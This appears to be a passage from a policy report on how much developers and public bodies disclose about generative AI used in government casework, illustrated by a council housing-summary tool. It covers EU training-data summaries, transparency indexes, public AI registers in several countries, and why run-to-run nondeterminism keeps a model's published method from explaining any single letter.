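The form has no column for the public or for organisations that only use a finished product. Regulators receive less than the table suggests, because providers hand over the entries meant for them only when the AI Office asks and states a purpose. Article 78 of the Act obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets. Downstream providers should get their entries without asking, but those entries leave out how the provider selected data and searched for bias. A firm building a tool for benefit claims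 would probably want both more than a twenty-word description of the architecture. The missing entry for weaknesses is also odd, since Article 53 requires providers to give these firms a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations.

A council in an EU country that built its own summarising tool on a model would normally count as a downstream provider under the EU AI Act. If it bought the tool ready-made, it would have to ask its supplier for information about the model. An English council that uses a tool only in the UK cannot rely on the Act in either case, so it depends on its contract and on public information.

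The Commission designed the public summary mainly for copyright holders and other people with rights in the data. A provider must name the largest public datasets it used and list the top 10% of the website domains it crawled, ranked by the amount of content it took, though smaller companies can list fewer domains. It does not have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its training data. For data licensed from rightsholders, it only has to confirm that it has licences and tick the type of content, such as text or images.

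The top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a model trained on 11 trillion tokens falls in the same range as one trained on 100 trillion. Open Future had proposed precise figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* describes much of the resulting template as watered down. The template also excludes documents that a system retrieves while running. That is reasonable in a summary of training, but if the housing tool retrieved an outdated council policy, the summary would not show it.

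### How providers have complied

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, suggests that companies took advantage of this. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

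The five documents were scored on up to 242 points. The document for Apertus, a public Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The one for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened a channel for downstream providers to report problems.

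By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker from the same Dublin group, AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Newly released models explain some of the rise from five, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines prompted more summaries than the template had. The summaries are mediocre in quality. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+.

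These grades are stricter than the law because the lab counts optional fields as compulsory, so a D does not prove a breach. But some of the gaps are in compulsory fields. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers also mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without identifying the version, so outsiders could not check which pages the model was trained on.

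California law requires developers to disclose a "high-level summary" of their training data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures under the law were broad and general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest comparison of developers, Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computation, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects afterwards. Some would interest a council directly, for example whether the developer publishes its default system prompt, a log of changes, and its largest government contracts.

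In the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports on themselves and the researchers compiled reports on six others, partly with an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then object or disclose more, and scores rose at this stage by almost ten points on average.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies did worst on disclosing what went into the model, the information most important for a methodology explanation, with an average of 9.2 points out of 34. Mistral and Midjourney earned no points in this area, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each.

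The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. It has fallen since then partly because the researchers added 55 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter, and because only half as many companies submitted reports. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

As of early December 2026, the latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was from December 2025. That edition's scores therefore describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since overtaken. Microsoft, a large supplier to governments, declined to take part and has no score.

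A high score means that a company disclosed something on most topics, not that the information is true or that a buyer could use it. A company can even earn a point by explaining that it lacks a figure and naming the firm that has it. A company with a good record also may not make the next disclosure. For example, the AI Accountability Lab could not find a training summary for IBM's Granite 4.1 or 4.2.

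### Open weights and open methods

People often call a model "open" when anyone can download its weights. A fully open model also comes with its training data and the code used to build the model. The table shows this difference for three models from 2025. Its last row gives the lab's grades for transparency and usefulness, which are for newer models in the case of OpenAI and DeepSeek.

| | OpenAI o3 (closed) | DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | Apertus (fully open) |
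|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Released | Released |
| Architecture and size | Withheld | 671 billion parameters, with a detailed description | 8 or 70 billion parameters, with a detailed description |
| Training data | General description | General description | Released, or described so that others can rebuild it |
| Filtering | General description | General description | Released as code |
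| Training stages | Outline | Detailed paper | Detailed paper and code |
| Computation | Withheld | Published | Published |
| Evaluations | Published | Published | Published |
| Old versions | Available until OpenAI retires them | Anyone can keep a copy | Anyone can keep a copy |
| Training summary | C+ and D+ (GPT-6 Astra) | D+ and D+ (DeepSeek-V4) | A and A+ |

A developer that releases its model's weights may still reveal little about how it made the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all released the weights of the models assessed, averaged 30 points in the index, ten below the average for all companies. DeepSeek's latest summary of training data also has a lower transparency grade than OpenAI's. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI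 requires.

A council that holds a model's weights can run the model on its own computers and keep the same version for years. An auditor who wants to rerun a claimant's file would gain more from this than from a list of the websites used to train the model.

Fully open models are rarer, and some are publicly funded. A Swiss consortium trained Apertus on public supercomputers. The training summary for PLLuM, a model from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, earned a B+ and a C+, better than any from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Apertus is much less capable than the leading closed models, so an agency that insists on full openness may get worse summaries from its model, though it can better document how they were produced.

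### Why developers withhold information

Developers usually cite competition as their reason for withholding details of their training data. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) calls this data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Finding a good mixture of data takes many expensive experiments, and a rival could copy the result for free. This is a fair argument for keeping exact proportions and filtering rules from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a regulator bound to confidentiality. Under the EU form, the more precise figures go to the regulator in confidence.

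The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to other businesses, although one company told Wan and colleagues that this type of transparency does not suit such firms. These three may risk less by disclosing information, however, because none of them is competing to build the most capable model.

Developers also withhold information for security reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for publishing nothing about the model's size, data or training method. The security concern is strongest for weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall them. Detailed filtering rules might also help someone slip harmful text into the training data. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing how much English housing law a model's training data contains.

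Developers seldom mention copyright as a reason, though it may matter more than the other two. A company that names its sources gives their owners evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit, from a group of authors, for $1.5 billion. Reddit sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped websites in Anthropic's summary. This does not prove that Anthropic left the information out to avoid lawsuits. But fear of lawsuits is not a valid justification in the EU, where the summary exists partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

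Large companies can hardly plead the burden of paperwork either, when SpeakLeash, an open collaboration in Poland, published a summary months before they did.

More disclosure would not necessarily help a council, however. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosure with nutrition labels on food and argues that policymakers have made too little use of research on what makes a disclosure effective. The EU summary might help a novelist decide whether to sue, but it contains nothing to help a housing manager judge whether the tool can be trusted with hospital letters.

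### What a deployer would still not know

If the council switched to Apertus and had access to everything, the training data alone would be about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person around 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Software could search the data for text about missed appointments, but finding such text would not show that it had affected the claimant's letter.

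The council also would not know how often its summaries leave out medical evidence, because the developer never tested the model on the council's files. To find out, staff would have to take a few hundred closed cases, list the important documents in each, and count how many the summaries missed. They would have to repeat this whenever the model or its instructions changed.

Even a developer's fullest documentation covers only the model. It omits the system prompt instructing the housing tool to avoid medical detail, the policy document the tool retrieved, and how long the caseworker spent checking the draft. The council and its supplier made those choices, so only they can disclose them.

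## What do public bodies publish about the generative AI they use?

Only the council and its supplier know that the housing tool's instructions rule out medical detail. Several governments now require public bodies to disclose some of what they know about their AI. A register or inventory lists individual AI systems or uses of AI, while a transparency statement describes an agency's use of AI in general.

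### Who has to publish, and what

The UK's scheme is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing one tool. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, it is mandatory for government departments and for arm's-length bodies (public organisations that ministers do not run directly) that deal with the public. They must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. The government only recommends the standard to local authorities, so the council does not have to publish a record of its housing tool.

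The UK had more than 70 records in May 2025, according to *Working in the open*, a government progress page. In November 2025, a minister told an MP that there were "over 36", apparently a miscount, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* later counted 136, from 73 public bodies.

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) report in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* that the inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, and most basic and applied research. Agencies can also withhold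 entries from the public version where the law protects the information, but not to avoid embarrassment.

The size of the inventory is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 in a year, but told FedScoop that its reporting had changed more than its use of AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The final files show total growth of 69%. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put it at 105%, but started from a lower 2024 figure of 1,757. The clearest figures for generative AI are older. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the US audit office GAO, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

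Canada published its first federal register of AI uses in November 2025. It covers 409 systems at 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) says the register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as virtual assistants and spell checkers. A second version is due by the end of 2026. Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* commits the government to explaining in the register how agencies' models were trained and what the agencies do about bias.

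Australia requires its non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the main departments, to publish statements about their AI use, each covering a whole agency. The defence portfolio and the national intelligence agencies are exempt. *Transparency and GenAI*, published on the New Zealand government's digital guidance site, Digital.govt.nz, "strongly" recommends that each agency publish an up-to-date register of all its generative AI use, but does not require it.

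The four compulsory or centrally run schemes collect quite different information:

| | UK record | US inventory | Canada's register | Australian statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry covers | A tool | A use of AI | A system | An agency |
| Model | Name, version and performance | Broad type, such as generative AI | Capabilities, such as "large language model" | No field |
| Supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No field |
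| Data | Data for building and running the tool | Training and test data, and whether personal data is involved | Data sources and personal information banks | No field |
| Human review | Yes | No field since 2025 | No field | In general terms |
| Risks | Risks and impact assessments | Deployed high-impact uses only | No field | Monitoring measures |
| Appeals | Yes | Deployed high-impact uses only | No field | No field |

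The UK template is the most useful of these for a claimant or an auditor, because it connects a model to the decision that officials make with it. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, which covers 72 countries, report that only the US has a field for appeals. The UK template has one too, which they seem to have overlooked. Their wider finding is still convincing: almost every register names the system and the organisation responsible, but very few cover legal basis or outside evaluation.

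### Everyday drafting and summarising

US federal agencies can collectively report any AI uses that appear on OMB's list of 20 common commercial uses. The list would cover both the caseworker's summary and her draft letter if she worked for one of these agencies. Her agency would confirm that somebody there uses AI for "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" and for first drafts, but it would not have to say which office did so, on what files, or who checked the results.

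This covers much of what officials do with generative AI. An OMB official told FedScoop that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. In the separate file for commercial products, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but Das and colleagues note that OMB did not ask agencies about the data or oversight involved. Some agencies do write individual entries, and GovExec counted 102 that involve Copilot.

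Agencies must report a common use individually if it is "high-impact", which depends on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this was "extremely narrow". The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, thought it would be easier to decide whether AI played any part in the decision. Friedler's test suits the housing case better, because under the current test an agency could argue that its summary was never a principal basis for a refusal, even if leaving out the hospital letter settled the outcome. The agency could also classify the summary as high-impact, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did with "Summarization of Clinical Data".

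In an example from New Zealand's guidance, an official who wants to use generative AI for a report first records the use in the agency's public register, including what data went in and what the output was for. That is far more detail than any other scheme provides. But 10,000 employees are unlikely to do this every time they open a chatbot, and an internal log of runs could hold much of the same information. The guidance also suggests that the official can explain how the outputs were made as they get used to generative AI, but familiarity with a tool does not give anyone that ability.

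### A UK record for a generative tool

UK records cover a fair number of generative tools. Computer Weekly lists chatbots at Network Rail and the Ministry of Justice, and a language model that sorts written enquiries to the Foreign Office. The Public Sector Fraud Authority, which helps departments prevent fraud, has a tool that drafts fraud risk assessments. This tool is closer to the council's case, because an official gives a model documents and gets back a draft containing judgements. OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reproduces the tool's short description, which can be compared with the purpose of each part of the full template.

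The description mentions "Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT)" and large language models. This does not identify the model's developer, because GPT is both a general type of model and part of the name of OpenAI's products. The description also omits the version, although the template has fields for both the model's name and its version.

The tool generates drafts "by reference to a defined set of source documents". This suggests that it uses retrieval, but it is unclear how it selects passages and whether the model can also draw on what it learned in training. If it can, a risk in the draft might come from neither the documents nor the facts of the case. The template's section on the tool's technical design is the place to explain this.

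The description does not name the source documents that make up the data. Past fraud cases would produce different drafts from general guidance on fraud. A reader would learn nothing from either about the model's own training data, which the authority probably could not describe.

The only signs of human review are the word "draft" and a note that the authority and outside teams it works with use the tool. Somebody presumably edits the text before it becomes an assessment. The template has separate fields for the decisions people take, the training they need, and how the output fits into the wider process. A good entry would include what reviewers compare the draft with and how often they find a missing or invented risk. "A trained official reviews all outputs" would fill the field without showing how thorough the review is.

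Even a long record can go out of date. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) examines the record for a police tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse. The tool is not generative, but its record uses the same template. Published in 2022, the record lists the data sources and 46 risk factors, and includes a commitment to an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the police had not added the assessment. They had put the project on hold, but a reader could learn this only from other sources.

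### How good the entries are

Nobody outside the publishing organisation checks a UK record, and Pi and colleagues found no penalty for failing to publish one. Budget rules create some pressure to publish, because departments that want to spend money on higher-risk digital projects must explain how they will meet the requirement. However, the official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), says that answering "no" will not lead to automatic rejection. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has called for better compliance, according to *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights* by the campaigning charity Glitch.

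It is difficult to say how many records are missing from the UK's ATRS because there is apparently no fuller list to compare it with. When a minister was asked in February 2026 whether the government keeps a register of its AI systems, they pointed to the ATRS itself (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

The US register has more fields than those of other countries, but agencies leave many of them empty. Das and Guha calculated that the average field was filled in for 54.9% of the entries. Registers in Argentina and Singapore reached 100%, but they have only five and eight fields respectively, so a high completion rate can mean that a government asked for very little.

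Das and colleagues tracked the same US entries from year to year and found that the inventory had become less informative about oversight as it grew. For 2025, OMB dropped the question of whether a system could act without direct human involvement. It also dropped a question about documentation, which only 17.2% of entries in 2024 had described as complete. Of the 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were not classed as high-impact a year later, so agencies did not have to answer the questions on monitoring and appeals for those 44. The Department of Justice justified 32 of its classifications with the same sentence. Veterans Affairs left the question on operator training blank in every high-impact entry.

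None of this proves that the agencies supervise their AI badly. Veterans Affairs may train its staff well and not have reported it. But the public cannot tell poor supervision from incomplete reporting. Each year's file replaces the last, and many entries lack a permanent identifier, so noticing that an answer has disappeared takes a research project.

Canada's register has fewer fields and a similar gap. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 24.4% of the register's entries did not specify their data practices. Entries rarely described how staff learn to interpret the outputs or recognise failures. Many did not mention uncertainty, even where the system's task was summarising, which always risks leaving things out.

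Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 173 Australian agencies in November 2025 and found 101 statements, as reported in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*. They counted only pages with a clear title, so some of the other 72 agencies may have published statements in less obvious places. That would fit *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S. The 101 statements averaged 554 words and required roughly a university reading level. All discussed compliance with regulations, but only 74% covered effects on the public and 41% defined AI.

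Agencies that deal with vulnerable people often published the most reassuring statements. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, says that it does not use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decisions. Pan and colleagues note that such statements seldom explain how the human oversight works, for example how often staff reject the AI's output.

Agencies also share wording. The APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* shows which parts of that department's statement appear elsewhere. Eleven other agencies use the heading "Artificial intelligence transparency statement", and three use "Decision making and administrative action". These shared headings are weak evidence of copying, because the first is the name of the document and the second is a category from the government's classification. The tracker also labels a sentence about following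 the government's AI policy as template language. An agency can reasonably borrow a sentence like that, but not a description of how its staff check a summary.

The tracker's dated changes show that the department made only small edits between November 2025 and May 2026, the largest adding 437 characters. On 25 August 2026 the statement grew by 5,747 characters. The new version says that staff treat AI outputs as drafts or starting points, "not for decision-making", but it also lists "preparing draft advice or recommendations for human consideration" under decision making. Someone affected by one of the department's decisions could not tell from the statement whether AI had contributed to it.

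### What an agency can learn from its supplier

Some fields are empty because the agency does not know the answer. US agencies must describe the data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate a model. An agency that buys access to a commercial model can repeat what the developer has published, usually very little, and describe any tests of its own. In Canada, outside vendors built 38.1% of the 409 registered systems, and Microsoft alone accounts for 46. The entry for one legal research tool states that "all content is maintained within the Westlaw platform" but does not describe that content.

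*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "externalisation" for the developer's control over the training data, the design and often the evaluation. Evaluation is the part public bodies can most easily do themselves. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on outside models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips. A developer's general test results would not have revealed this error, but a few dozen test questions about the city's employment rules might have.

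In an answer of November 2025, the UK minister said that suppliers must provide enough information for a transparency record, with exemptions for commercially sensitive material. How much this achieves depends on the contract. European model contract clauses for public buyers, which grew out of the City of Amsterdam's, oblige the supplier to help explain how a system arrived at a particular outcome. This is a reasonable requirement for a scoring system, but it may be impossible to meet for a large language model, because the supplier often depends on another company's model, and even that company may be unable to explain why the model produced a particular sentence.

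The council would do better to ask its supplier for the model's name and version, the system prompt, a list of the documents the tool retrieves, and notice before any of these change. The supplier can certainly provide these, and can also let the council test the tool on closed housing cases before paying for it. The contract should allow the council to publish the supplier's answers, since a confidentiality clause could otherwise keep them out of a register. A small council buying a standard licence from Microsoft has little power to negotiate such terms, so a central purchasing body would be better placed to obtain them for everyone.

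Buying from a reputable supplier also doesn't solve the whole problem. Many Australian agencies use Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Pan and colleagues observe that the purchasing process can address issues such as data security, but not how thousands of employees then choose to use the tool.

### Different systems, different entries

Registers mostly use the same form for every system, from a benefits calculator to a chatbot. Rystrøm and colleagues divide government AI into five kinds, according to what officials and the public can do with each. They wrote the typology for researchers, but it could also help public bodies decide what a useful register entry should contain.

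| Kind of system | Example | What an entry most needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded: people wrote the rules | Texas's benefits eligibility system | The rules, their legal basis and the date of the last change |
| Glass-box: learned from data, but experts can read the result | A Pennsylvania county's child-welfare risk score | The factors and how much each one counts |
| Black-box: learned for one task, and experts cannot read the result | Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool | The training data, and error rates for different groups |
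| General-purpose: trained broadly, then adapted to many tasks | New York's MyCity chatbot | The model and version, instructions, documents supplied and tests on the agency's own task |
| Agentic: takes actions over several steps | Estonia's planned version of its Bürokratt assistant | All of the above for general-purpose systems, plus what it can access, which actions need approval and how staff can stop it |

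Publishing the rules of a hand-coded system can come close to explaining its decisions, because claimants can apply the rules to their own facts. A general-purpose model has no such rules to publish. Naming the model doesn't show what it is used for, since the same model could translate leaflets in one council office and summarise medical evidence in another. The council would need to publish a separate entry for each use, with its own test results.

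Tailoring forms to the type of algorithm is practical. According to Pi and colleagues, China's algorithm registration system has a different self-assessment template for each of seven types, two of which are for generative AI. The system applies to companies rather than public bodies, and most of what companies submit goes only to the regulator. The UK publishes its records in full but uses the same template for language models and for the rule-based systems that make up about a tenth of its register.

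## Why does knowing the method not explain a particular output?

Even a perfect register entry, with the model's version, its instructions and the council's own test results, would not tell the claimant why her letter contained the words "without good reason". A distinction from the philosophy of science helps to locate what is missing. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that a person can know about a program:

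- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Someone can understand a program's algorithm, its code or a particular run without understanding the other two. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a balloon-borne telescope even if its algorithm and code are sound, so an investigator would also need to know what happened on that particular flight.

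Functional transparency has two parts for a language model because, as Creel points out, a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. A developer can describe next-token training in a paragraph, but nobody has a comparable description of what the model learned to do with a housing file. Structural transparency helps little, because the code that runs a transformer mostly multiplies tables of numbers. Run transparency would be the easiest of the three for a council to improve, by keeping the full input, settings and output for each letter.

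Even a complete record of the run would not explain the output. Creel observes that someone with access to a network could trace every neuron's response to a picture and still not know how much each neuron contributed to the result.

### A rule that explains its own results

Suppose the council used a points rule instead of a language model. In this invented scheme, an applicant needs 40 points. She gets 20 if her rent takes more than a third of her income, 15 if her savings are below £6,000, and 10 for each dependent child. She loses 5 for each appointment she missed without good reason. The claimant has a high rent, few savings, one child and two missed appointments:

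$$20 + 15 + 10 - (2 \times 5) = 35$$

The council refuses support because she is five points short. The sum also shows that she would have 40 points and qualify if the council excused the appointment she missed while in hospital. Both she and a judge can check this by hand.

The calculation doesn't explain why an official decided that being in hospital was not a good reason, or why someone chose that size of penalty. But the claimant can see exactly where those judgements entered the calculation and challenge them there.

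With the model's letter, the method and the file together yield only a probability for each possible letter:

$$P(y \mid x, \theta, s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta, s)$$

Here x is the whole input, including hidden instructions, θ is the set of weights, and s is the settings, such as the temperature. The generated letter, y, consists of n tokens, and the probability of each token depends on those before it. The caseworker receives one sample from this distribution.

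Any exact letter is extremely improbable. If each of 400 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole letter would be about one in two quintillion. It is more useful to estimate the probability of a group of letters, such as all those that give missed appointments as the ground for refusal. The council could do this by running the file through the model 100 times. Perhaps 70 drafts would cite missed appointments, 20 would cite savings and 10 would recommend support.

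The council would then know roughly how likely this ground was, but not which parts of the file made it likely or why the claimant's letter was one of the 70 and not one of the 10. The software's random numbers determined which group the letter fell into, but that is no reason to refuse anyone housing support.

### Why the method falls short

A methodology explanation is the same for every output, but that fact alone does not show why the explanation cannot by itself account for the difference between a refusal and an offer of support. The points rule is also the same for everyone, yet it explains individual results because a person can apply it to one claimant's data and follow it through to the result.

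Nobody can do this with a language model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules. In a sense the weights are the rule, since feeding the file through them produces the letter's probabilities just as the addition produces 35. But generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a 400-token letter from Llama 3.1 405B takes more than 300 trillion operations, even without counting the work of reading the file. At one operation per second, a person would need about ten million years to work through them, and the result would be the same letter without a reason for it.

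Understanding one output would not make the whole model transparent either. Creel warns that a person might be able to trace only the easiest path through a program, such as one that immediately produces an error message, and concludes that neither kind of transparency can substitute for the other.

The published method also omits much of what affects a particular output. The council can ask its supplier about hidden instructions and retrieved documents, but it may not notice changes made by the companies its supplier relies on. Even a model's name may not identify which model produced the output. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. Such an alias lets a developer substitute another model without the customer changing anything.

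Researchers also have trouble establishing which model version and settings produced an output. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of automated graders, requested the "latest" version of one system in its main runs but did not log which version answered. A separate check that day suggests it was the same version throughout, but a caseworker would be unlikely to run such a check. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) queried models from several companies and had to record the default sampling settings as unknown because the providers do not disclose them.

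A setting in the council's records may never have taken effect. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to other companies' models, warns that OpenRouter ignores any temperature a customer sets for that model. Defaults also differ between models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the default reasoning effort as medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2. If a supplier switches from one to the other without specifying the effort, the costs, speed and results change without an error message. Suppliers can also have requests that a safety filter declines retried on another model, so the model named in the council's records might not be the one that wrote the letter.

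Users sometimes suspect a change they cannot demonstrate. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports weeks of complaints that the previous model had quietly got worse. Anthropic denied that any changes it made were meant to redirect computing power to other projects, but that denial addresses motive and doesn't explain what changed.

Some services return a "system fingerprint" with each output, a code that identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration that produced it. OpenAI expects its updates to change this code perhaps a few times a year. If the council stored the code with each letter, an auditor could tell that something had changed between two letters, but not what had changed.

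### The same request, a different letter

Even if nothing has changed, the next run may produce a different letter. This variation is intended at ordinary temperatures, but it usually persists even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

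The cause begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Rounding would give the same error each time if the software always added the numbers in the same order. But servers save time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how the software divides up its sums. The wording of the claimant's letter could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an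 unpredictable order, because the calculations in a normal run don't depend on which processor finishes first.

These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four fairly small models, token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved significantly between runs, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar pattern in Jev, a system that returns probabilities instead of text. Whenever Jev changed its verdict between runs, its average probability for that item was within 0.1 of an even split.

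This suggests that outcomes are most likely to flip in finely balanced cases, where a claimant most needs a reason. This is only a rough guide, however, because a near-tie between two words need not be a near-tie between two outcomes, as with Feynman's birthplace, which was never in doubt.

Counting different texts therefore exaggerates the problem. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model, but the outputs shared most of their words. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a test closer to the council's summaries, in which a model listed the legal issues in court judgments twice at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The two sets of lists scored 78.3% for agreement, where 100% would mean they were identical, and the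 model agreed with human experts about as well. A housing summary could likewise omit a document that an earlier run had included, even if nobody had changed the tool.

A model can also reach different conclusions when asked the same question again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US appeal cases on which the judges had disagreed and asked each model 20 times per case which side should win. At temperature zero, Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The models date from 2024 and the questions were deliberately hard, so the figures don't predict how often a current model would give conflicting answers about a routine housing file. The more lasting finding is that a legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The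 answers differed only in the weight they gave to each argument. A caseworker who read one such answer would have no reason to suspect that the opposite answer was also possible.

Newer models often don't offer temperature zero. Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with economics exam questions, notes that Microsoft's Azure service does not support the setting for reasoning models and that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts but ignores it. When the experimenter sent DeepSeek's R1 the same prompt twice, both answers were correct but the working differed.

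A fixed seed makes the software draw the same random numbers again, but it is only a partial remedy. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* says that outputs may vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both match. In its example, GPT-4o writes a story about the beginning of the universe three times, and the third story departs from the other two in its third sentence.

A proper fix is to use calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 answers were identical. But these routines are slower. In a separate test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvement. *CoRun* (2026) found that such routines could cut the amount of work a server handles by up to 74%.

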